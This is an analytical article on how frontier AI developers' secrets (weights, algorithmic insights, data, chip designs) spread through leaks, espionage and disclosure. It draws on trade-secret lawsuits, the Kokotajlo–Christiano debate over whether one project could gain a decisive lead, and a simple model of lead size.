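# How leaks, espionage and voluntary disclosure spread frontier AI know-how between developers

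## What AI developers keep secret and the three ways it gets out

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are American examples, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI follow them closely. These companies all build on the same published research, so part of what separates them is know-how that each has worked out for itself and keeps secret. It rarely stays in one company for good, and how quickly it reaches competitors largely determines how far ahead a leading developer can get, and for how long.

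In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described competing AI projects that each draw on public knowledge and their own hoard of secret innovations. In his account, the project with the biggest hoard leads, and innovations leave the hoard when people leak them, spies steal them, or projects sell or use them in forms that others can easily copy. Kokotajlo guessed that much faster AI progress would raise the rate of leaks and successful spying only a little, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. He added that new AI technologies might make leaking and spying either easier or harder. He was not particularly confident and hoped someone would explore the question in depth.

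### What a rival would want

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sorted the trade secrets of AI development into finished models and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into making them. Toner runs a Georgetown University center on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

A finished model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. For a leading model the file is probably several terabytes, so it is awkward but possible to smuggle out. Whoever has it can run the model the same day, adapt it and build on it, without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Companies generally make the weights their first security priority.

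An algorithmic insight, which Toner calls an algorithmic secret, is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, is the fullest treatment of the subject and includes techniques from every stage of a model's life. Some concern the main training run, such as the model's architecture or a way of cleaning data. Others improve the model after that run or make it cheaper to operate for customers. Weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public do not count.

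Together, insights can save a developer a great deal of computing power. RAND researchers cite an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a roughly 2.8-fold reduction per year. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old techniques would need about eight times the computing power to get the same result.

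Stolen weights give their holder a single model that ages, while an insight can improve every model the holder builds later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call this a "generative advantage" and use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its further training. A spy who obtained the method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but the spy's employer could have made all its later language models much more useful. To put the method to work, the employer would have needed computing power, data and engineers. A group without these can still sell an insight to someone better equipped, or use it to fix one particular weakness. Stolen weights take far fewer resources to use. The two assets also overlap somewhat, since a person who studies stolen weights can work out some of the techniques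 behind them.

Training data comes third. It includes text collections of trillions of words, examples that experts wrote for important uses, and large sets of ratings that compare one answer with another. A rival can train its own models on this data directly, though it must still pay for the training. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies such data to leading American developers, and Toner judges that much of the stolen data could help train advanced models.

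Chip designs are the most sensitive hardware secrets and perhaps the hardest to use. A thief needs a factory that can make the chip, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the overwhelming majority of leading-edge factories. People still steal the designs. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had copied large volumes of confidential files, many about Google's AI chips, while working at the company.

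### How easily an insight gets away

Model weights are harder to steal because they are large, and a developer knows where they are stored, whereas insights are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to secure. Size is the amount of information in it, since one person can memorize a small idea but not a large system. Access is the number of people who need it for their work, each of whom is another possible source. Medium is the form it takes, which determines whether a thief would target a server, a document or a conversation. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product's behavior, speed or published test results.

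Two more properties affect how much an insight is worth to a rival, not how easily it gets out. Transferability is how well the insight applies to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else finds it.

The attention mechanism shows how small an important insight can be. It lets a language model use the surrounding words when processing each word. For every word, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with the keys of the other words, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture built around this operation, in 2017.

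At the other extreme is a complete training pipeline, the whole apparatus that turns raw data into a finished model. The RAND authors offer both as examples without scoring them on every property. A rough scoring from what is publicly known looks like this:

| Property | Attention mechanism | Complete training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One line of algebra, or a few spoken sentences | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
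| Access | Nearly everyone who works on the model's design | Many people for a part, few for the whole |
| Medium | Memory, code, notes, the layout of the weights | Code, settings, internal documents, the team's unwritten habits |
| Observability | Hard to tell from answers, obvious to a holder of the weights | Very little from outside |
| Transferability | Text, images and sound, on most hardware | Partly tied to the developer's own chips, data and software |
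| Shelf life | Still in wide use nine years after publication | Parts go out of date with each new model |

The pipeline as a whole is much safer, but it consists of hundreds of smaller choices, and a rival stuck on one problem may need only one of them. Toner points out that an algorithmic secret often fits into a few sentences, perhaps one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that something as important as attention could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is the judgment of about twenty experts rather than a measurement, but it is plausible given how short the attention formula above is.

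### Three channels

Two questions separate the channels: who acts to move the information, and whether the developer agrees to its release.

In a leak, someone on the developer's side lets information out without the developer's consent, by talking too freely, changing jobs or publishing the wrong file. Neither a rival nor anyone working for one has set out to take it.

Espionage is the deliberate taking of secret information by deceit or intrusion, for a state or a competitor. The spy may be a remote hacker or a trusted employee.

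In voluntary disclosure, the developer itself publishes a paper, releases a model for download, or sells access to a product from which others can learn. This category is somewhat broader than the selling and using that Kokotajlo had in mind, because it includes publishing for scientific credit or good will. The developer agrees to the release, though often not to everything that people then do with it.

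American trade-secret law instead separates cases by whether someone used "improper means" to get a secret. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), these include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing another person to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works, is not improper. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a developer that publishes a technique gives up its claim. Under these rules, most espionage is illegal, most use of voluntary disclosures is legal, and leaks can be either. Legality matters less for the size of a leader's lead than it does in court, because an insight is just as useful to a rival that got it lawfully.

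### The engineer who changes jobs

Toner says that algorithmic secrets frequently move between companies, and between countries, in the memories of engineers who change jobs. An engineer may take no files, but she still brings what she remembers to her new employer, without her old employer's agreement. The new employer chose to make her an offer, but it ordinarily wants a capable engineer, and it can't hire her for her ability without also getting what she remembers. Part of what she brings is tacit knowledge, skill that she has never written down and might struggle to put into words.

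Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft. She wrote that a different rule could expose employers to liability whenever they ask about a candidate's past work.

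A job move becomes espionage if the employee secretly copies files or if the new employer recruits them to get secrets. An engineer who quietly downloads files for use at the next company is taking them by deceit for a competitor, even if the competitor never asked. Apple accuses OpenAI of recruiting for secrets in a July 2026 suit over plans for AI devices. *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI recruited Apple's people and "extracted their knowledge" of confidential matters. OpenAI has since accused Apple of the same. *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Apple learned of a new device by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. The same report gives OpenAI's figure of 400 employees who have moved to it from Apple. Nobody outside the two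 companies can say which of so many hires were for talent and which, if any, were for secrets, so any tally of leaks through staff moves probably includes some espionage.

### The customer who trains a rival

In the second hard case, a company buys access to a competitor's model, asks it a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The competitor sold the answers willingly, but its terms of service usually forbid using them this way, and some buyers have opened accounts under false names to get around the ban.

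There is a respectable argument that distillation is espionage. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* draws on Compulife v. Newman, a 2020 appeals court ruling about a bot that collected 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking so many by machine might be improper because no human could have done it. A developer could similarly argue that collecting ten million answers from its model is improper, even though anyone can get one. The article treats the question as open and cites no published decision that directly addresses it.

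Sokhansanj (2026) disagrees in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. The distiller doesn't break into any system or see the weights or source code. It receives only the kind of output available to anyone with an account, which is hard to call secret. Sokhansanj adds that Compulife concerned a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. On this view, the training itself is not theft, and the use of false accounts is the clearer legal wrong.

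Distillation belongs under voluntary disclosure. Espionage takes secret information, and a model's ordinary answers are not secret, even if the customer uses a false name. The developer also controls this flow of information, for example by deciding whom to sell to and how much of the model's working to show, and could end it by withdrawing the product, whereas it has no such control over theft. The classification would change if a customer used trickery to extract something that the developer withholds from every customer, such as the full text of a model's hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this.

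### Independent rediscovery

Sometimes a rival develops the same innovation through its own work, so no know-how has spread. In Kewanee Oil v. Bicron, a 1974 case that the U.S. Department of Justice's *1136. Defenses* quotes for prosecutors, the Supreme Court wrote of any discovery that "very likely it will be discovered by more than one person". Such independent rediscovery seems especially likely among AI developers, who read the same papers and run into the same problems. Toner warned the Senate against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, since Chinese AI scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative".

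The Court also described a mixed case, in which a product based on a secret goes on sale and competitors, now knowing that the problem has a solution, may try harder to find it. One example is reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the concept among the insights that outsiders notice easily. A competitor that sees such a product learns through voluntary disclosure that the approach works, and if it then independently works out how to train a reasoning model, that is rediscovery.

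The distinction matters because better security slows leaks and espionage but does nothing to slow a rival's own research. It is also hard to apply, because in every case outsiders see only a second company with a similar model. The Justice Department advises prosecutors to establish how the defendant got the secret. That takes evidence such as download logs, messages or a witness, and no such evidence is public for most techniques that turn up at a second developer.

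## How the rate of spread sets the size of a leader's lead

How far ahead a leading developer stays depends on how quickly it makes discoveries compared with how quickly it loses secrets. Kokotajlo's guess about leaks and spies was part of an older debate about whether one AI project could ever get far enough ahead to dominate all the others.

### Whether one project can pull ahead

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a soft takeoff, in which AI speeds up progress enormously but continuously, across many projects at once. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already have transformed the world by the time the better version arrives. Kokotajlo heard him say that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

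People who share this view often conclude that no single project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has this advantage as soon as it could take over the world, even if it never tries. People who doubt that any project will get there argue that in a soft takeoff, rivals trade with the leader, steal from it and unite against it, so they are never far behind. On this argument, a project could pull far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

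Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of the pace but still put the chance of a single project gaining a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He argued from military history that, at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals, but if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is only 0.3 to 3 years, and technology projects do sometimes lead by that much. One weakness of the analogy, which a commenter pointed out, is that the German army of 1939, which Kokotajlo imagined sending back to 1910, would probably have run out of fuel there.

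Kokotajlo used his model of public and hoarded innovations to show that a leader can widen its lead without out-innovating all its rivals combined. Suppose that 1,000 innovations are public, the leader hoards 100 more, and nine rivals hoard 60 each. The rivals hold 540 secrets between them, but each can use only 1,060 innovations, while the leader can use 1,100. If the leader adds to its hoard slightly faster than any one rival does, the gap widens. It widens faster if having more innovations speeds up research.

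The argument depends on how fast a leader's private know-how spreads through leaks, spying and sales. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research. He also expected the pressure to earn money quickly not to grow in proportion, so a leading project could live for about five years on funds from investors, a parent company or a government. He conceded that Britain had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner starts a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks might cut that lead to six months midway through, by which time six months would be worth far more.

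### Trade and coalitions

Christiano's main reply was that companies sell access to their technology to fund further development, so a project that refuses to sell can afford less computing power and falls behind competitors that do. Investors can cover the difference for a while, but in an economy growing that fast, their initial wealth would soon be small by comparison. Kokotajlo granted much of this but answered that a government could tax the booming economy and give the money to a secretive project, which would then have both the funds and the technology it had withheld. A company can also sell a service without showing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

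Another objection is that the followers could form a coalition, sharing their discoveries with one another and shutting the leader out. The leader would then lose the public stock of discoveries its position depends on. Kokotajlo replied that such a coalition would be harder to run than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project and could gain the decisive advantage. This saves the claim partly by stretching the word "project", as he half admitted. His point about talented people is stronger, but it holds only if conversation matters more than computing power, since rivals can pool money and chips without telling each other everything they know. Christiano thought computing power mattered more.

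Christiano and Kokotajlo were closer on countries than on companies. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes. Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control of a government, by lobbying and other means, rather than fighting one.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had found a mistake that, as far as he could tell, his critics had missed. He had confused a lead in ideas (the number of innovations the leader has and the follower lacks) with a lead in time (how long the follower needs to get to where the leader is now).

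Suppose a follower lacks 300 of the leader's ideas and gains 100 a year, so it is three years behind. If every developer starts to move ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300-idea gap equals 0.3 years. The lead in time shrinks by 90% even if nothing leaks.

Kokotajlo explained the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Projects that hoard everything they discover are in this position. A leader that finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public research is like the front car when a strong wind, blowing equally on both cars, supplies 90% of its acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically. For such a leader, keeping a three-year lead throughout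 a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

This reversed most of the original argument, though Kokotajlo still considered a decisive advantage possible. He wrote that one corporation would probably have enough of a lead if 30% of the strategically relevant research took place inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A reader then asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas and not on the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and guessed that a better model would use ideas. Nobody has settled the question, so both leads are worth tracking.

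### A simple model

The correction describes what happens to an existing lead, but not how large a lead could grow in the first place given leaks, spying and sales. The following model is not Kokotajlo's, but it uses the same elements and gives a definite answer.

Let public ideas reach everyone at a rate of p a year. The leader finds another h a year and keeps them secret. Each secret escapes at a rate of r a year, and once out it is available to all. A hoard of H ideas then changes at the rate

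dH/dt = h − rH

A small hoard grows, because few secrets are there to escape. A large one shrinks. The hoard settles where gains equal losses, at H = h/r, and this is the lead in ideas. The follower, meanwhile, gains p public ideas a year plus the h that now escape each year. Dividing what it lacks by the speed at which it gains gives

lead in time = (h/r) / (p + h) = s/r

where s = h/(p + h) is the in-house share, the fraction of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself and keeps secret.

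A secret lasts 1/r on average, so a developer's lead in time is that average multiplied by the share of its new ideas that it finds itself. If secrets last a year on average, a developer that finds all its new ideas itself leads by a year, and one that finds 30% of them itself leads by 3.6 months.

When several channels are open, r is the sum of their rates. The yearly chances can't simply be added, because a secret can get out only once. At a rate of 1.0 a year, each secret has a 63% chance of getting out within the year. As an illustration, suppose s = 0.3, the same figure as Kokotajlo's 30%, and secrets get out at invented yearly rates of 0.3 through leaks, 0.2 through spying and 0.5 through voluntary disclosure.

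| Channels still open | Rate of spread r, per year | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks, spying and disclosure | 1.0 | 3.6 months |
| Leaks and disclosure | 0.8 | 4.5 months |
| Spying and disclosure | 0.7 | 5.1 months |
| Leaks and spying | 0.5 | 7.2 months |
| Leaks only | 0.3 | 12 months |
| Spying only | 0.2 | 18 months |

Ending disclosure doubles the lead. Stopping all espionage adds less than a month while the other two channels stay open, but almost five months if the developer has already stopped disclosing. Security therefore helps most when a developer gives little away, and is largely wasted on one that publishes or sells most of what it knows in a form others can copy.

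The benefit also arrives gradually, because the hoard of undisclosed know-how takes time to grow. In this example, half of that growth happens in about the first 1.4 years after disclosure ends.

### When everyone moves faster

If AI speeds up all research tenfold, p and h both rise by a factor of ten. The in-house share stays the same, and the outcome depends on what happens to r.

| Speed of research | Rate of spread | Lead in time | Lead in ideas |
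|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 3.6 months | As before |
| 10 times faster | As before | 3.6 months | 10 times larger |
| 10 times faster | 1.5 times higher | 2.4 months | 6.7 times larger |
| 10 times faster | 10 times higher | 11 days | As before |

Kokotajlo claimed in 2019 that leaks and spying would speed up only a little, which puts the leader somewhere between the second and third rows. The leader stays ahead by roughly as many months as before, but each month contains ten times as much progress. This is still far short of the thirty years' progress he uses as a yardstick for domination. A lead of 3.6 months amounts to three years of progress at the old pace if research runs ten times faster, and to thirty years only if it runs a hundred times faster.

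The correction, under which a tenfold speed-up cuts the lead in time to a tenth, describes the moment just after a sudden speed-up, while the second row describes the lead later on. At first, the leader has only the hoard of secrets it built at the old pace, and the follower needs about two weeks to make that up. The leader then finds secrets ten times faster, and each still takes a year on average to get out, so the hoard grows. The lead recovers to 2.6 months after one year and 3.3 months after two. A takeoff that lasts only a few months would end before the lead recovered much.

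If the pace of research keeps rising, the recovery is never complete. When all research accelerates at a steady rate of g a year, the lead in time is roughly s/(r + g), so acceleration shortens the lead as an additional leak would. If research speed doubles every year, g is about 0.69 and the example lead falls from 3.6 months to a little over two.

The main disagreement is over whether r would stay constant. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all others economically once AI matches people at most intellectual work. In the discussion of that paper, Kokotajlo repeated that know-how spreads at human speed, so engineers who take apart a foreign product and work out how to make it will need about as long as they do now, even if the country that designed it is innovating a hundred times faster.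 Davidson replied that copying is a kind of design work that starts with extra clues, so AI should speed it up at least as much as it speeds up design from scratch.

Much of this disagreement turned out to be about whether the follower also has AI. Kokotajlo had imagined a follower that relied on people, and he agreed that copying would speed up almost as much as research if both sides had equally good AI systems. A follower whose AI was six months behind would fall between those two cases. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff a six-month lag could be a huge handicap, perhaps as large as if the leader had a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. He also suspected that selling and publishing spread more technology than spying and hacking do.

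That suspicion matters because the channels may not all speed up equally. In the earlier example, research is ten times faster. If leaks and spying stay at human speed while AI makes rivals ten times quicker at learning from what the leader discloses, the total rate rises from 1.0 to 5.5 and the lead drops to about twenty days. If the leader then stops disclosing, the lead eventually grows to 7.2 months. In this scenario, a leader that keeps disclosing loses most of its lead through its own products and papers, even if Kokotajlo is entirely right about leaks and spies.

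### What the formula assumes

In the model, the follower has no secrets of its own. Real followers have some, so the lead depends on the difference between the two developers' stocks of secrets. A follower that makes secret discoveries half as fast as the leader, and loses them at the same rate, cuts the lead by slightly more than half. Two developers that accumulate secrets equally fast have no lead over each other, however many secrets each one holds.

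Followers also discover the leader's secrets independently. If they find each one at a rate of q a year, the lead becomes s/(r + q). With q at 0.5, the example lead is 2.4 months instead of 3.6, and ending disclosure lengthens it only to 3.6 months instead of 7.2. Rivals may also search harder once they know that something is possible, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls a "four minute mile" effect. If they do, a leader that hides its results as well as its methods would slow both rediscovery and spread.

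The formula leaves out the time a rival needs to put an escaped idea to use. With that delay included, the lead equals the in-house share multiplied by the average time between the leader's discovery and a rival's use of it. If rivals need three months to master each idea that gets out, the example lead rises from 3.6 to 4.5 months. This version holds even if secrets do not escape at a constant rate. It is an instance of Little's law, the result in queueing theory that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one stays.

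Finally, the model weights every idea equally. The leader's real advantage is smaller than the formula suggests if the most important secrets get out soonest, and larger if they stay secret longest. The experts at RAND's workshop saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so there is no clear reason to expect the formula to err in either direction.

### A follower that does its own research

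Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a closely related model, one in which the follower does research of its own. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long a country that pauses AI development stays ahead of one that does not. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If F is the leader's capability and B the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

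dB/dt = a + δ(F − B)

Here a is the follower's own research, which in the full model grows with its computing power and capability. The remaining term is diffusion, the know-how from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

When the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research advances at a slower constant speed a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. This has the same form as h/r, with δ as the rate of spread. Both developers then move at speed v, so dividing the gap by v gives a lead in time of (1 − a/v)/δ. This has the same form as s/r, but s is now the share of the leader's progress that the follower cannot match through its own research.

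The two models differ more when the leader stops. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Closing a gap of G takes (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind a moving leader and needs twelve months to catch one that has stopped. At constant speeds, this implies that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which closes about 13% of the gap a month. In the full model, where research accelerates, the figures are 81% and 10.6%. A rate of 10.6% a month is about 1.3 a year, close to the invented 1.0 above.

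The six- and twelve-month figures come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, not from measurements of real diffusion. The result is sensitive to them. With the catch-up time still at twelve months, a follower four months behind would get 94% of its progress from diffusion, and one eight months behind would get only 58%.

In Gan's full model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, whereas halving r in the formula s/r doubles the lead. This is because Gan's model starts with a fixed gap and a leader that has stopped, while the formula describes a leader that keeps working long enough to build a larger hoard. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for restrictions on chips, adds just 1.3 months to the catch-up time. The source of the follower's progress matters much more. A follower that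 stayed six months behind entirely through its own research would catch a stopped leader in six months instead of twelve, and secrecy would not slow it.

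## Leaks: staff moves, talk and accidental releases

The leak rate of 0.3 a year in the example above is invented, and nobody has published a measured one for AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from American manufacturing. The economist Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) uses data from 100 firms with active research programs in thirteen industries. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, they knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

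An average of a year corresponds to a rate of spread of 1.0 in the model. That average covers every way of finding out, including buying the product and taking it apart, so leaks alone must be slower. The figure for development decisions is a closer measure of leaks, because nobody can take apart a product that doesn't exist yet. It implies a rate of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 a year, but for secrets that are easy to pass on, about what a rival is working on rather than how it does the work.

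Firms take longer to use a secret than to hear it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study of citations, estimated the typical lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags include the time the second firm spends building on the idea and publishing the result, since a citation appears only after that. AI developers work on much shorter cycles than the firms in either study, so their secrets may well leak sooner.

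### People who change employer

A job move can carry more kinds of know-how than any other leak. An engineer who changes jobs brings techniques, tacit skill and knowledge of what her old colleagues tried without success, so her new employer can avoid the same dead ends. If a technique is quick to explain, she can pass it on during her first day, or even in the job interview. A rival that wants a whole training pipeline has to hire several people and give them time to rebuild it.

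One employee may know many of a company's secrets. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, compared insiders with well-connected outsiders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He guesses that a technical employee has more than half of the private information that the company's chief executive has and such an outsider lacks, even though companies keep some projects from most of their staff.

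Some employees leave to start a competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and employees of hard disk drive makers had founded rivals in the same way decades earlier. Franco and Filson (2008), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, built an economic model of such industries, in which employees learn their employer's know-how and then use it in their own firms. The model's outcome is efficient because employees in effect pay for the chance to learn. But a developer trying to stay ahead still loses its lead, whether or not the industry as a whole gains.

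In many places employers can slow these moves with non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, refuses to enforce them. A rule dating from 1872 voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the state's Supreme Court held that even a limited restraint is void. Since 2024 the rule has expressly covered agreements signed in other states. California courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which some judges elsewhere bar a person from a new job because she could hardly do it without using her old employer's secrets.

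British law is more permissive of non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, held some of its staff there to non-competes of up to a year. If secrets last a year on average, most of what an employee knew would have got out by other routes by the end of a full-year non-compete.

### The lawsuits over departing staff

California employers can still make staff sign confidentiality agreements and can sue over stolen trade secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are suing more often because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for their technology.

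In September 2025, xAI filed a trade-secrets complaint against OpenAI that cited eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In the most important ruling so far, Judge Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports that she found xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged theft, or that the eight had used stolen secrets once they worked there.

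The second attempt relied on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a senior xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025, and lagged in the reinforcement learning techniques that Li understood. OpenAI replied that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Judge Lin dismissed the case on June 15, 2026, and xAI cannot bring the same claims again, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). A separate xAI suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still active then. In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026).

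Apple's suit against OpenAI is still open, as are the counterclaims that OpenAI filed on November 27, 2026. Apple also sued two of its former employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. They and OpenAI deny Apple's allegations, and Apple denies OpenAI's. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that, according to Apple, OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information. The companies also dispute how Apple gathered its evidence. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI accuses Apple of reading former employees' personal devices and accounts after they leave. The case concerns consumer hardware, so it provides little evidence of how techniques for training models spread.

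These cases suggest that the law does much more against copied files, which leave a record, than against what an engineer explains from memory.

### Talk between engineers

Engineers also pass on know-how without changing jobs. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which melt scrap and roll it into new products. At all ten firms he picked by size or at random, staff routinely traded proprietary know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the answer was useful but not vital to his own firm, and would expect a similar favor later. Some firms trained competitors' workers for free. Von Hippel also included an eleventh firm, Quanex, which refused to trade and barred visitors, because managers elsewhere named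 it as the exception.

One minimill kept its method of rolling a particular steel shape secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. The secret apparently got out when production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Something similar happens among AI researchers. Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and some researchers have told him, unprompted, things that looked like leaks of important proprietary information. In conversation, researchers can pass on a short technique, an experimental result or the news that an approach has failed. If they hold back vital information, as the steel engineers tried to, talk mostly spreads less valuable secrets.

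The more people know a technique, the sooner it is likely to leak, even if almost all of them are discreet. Suppose 1,000 people know it and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting it slip. The leak rate is then one a year, and the technique stays secret for a year on average. If 50 people know it, the rate falls to 0.05 a year and the average rises to 20 years. This calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk, but rivals probably most want to meet the 50 who know the most.

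### Remarks to the press

A press report reaches every competitor on the same day, but it usually conveys much less than an employee who moves to one of them. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some staff considered a breakthrough in mathematical problem solving. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which grew out of that work. Rivals could learn from the early reports that OpenAI had found something, but not how to build it.

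In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said was the model's design. It reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and used a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each word. OpenAI did not confirm the details, so a rival that wanted to rely on them had to test them at its own expense.

### The Claude Code leak

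In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published confidential material twice within days. It first left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Mythos. Then it released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Fortune).

Claude Code consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Customers normally receive the harness in a compressed, hard-to-read form. On March 30 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 with a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held all the original code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Chaofan Shou noticed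 the file and posted about it on X. The archive held about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. It had exposed an early version of the same tool in a similar way in February 2025.

The code revealed the whole structure of the harness and some internal data on model performance. It also contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not released. One feature let Claude keep working in the background while the user was idle, and another let it review a finished session and apply the lessons to later ones. Competitors could see what Anthropic planned to sell next. The leak did not include the model's weights, and Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought that details of Anthropic's internal systems might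 still help a sophisticated reader understand how the company builds and runs its models.

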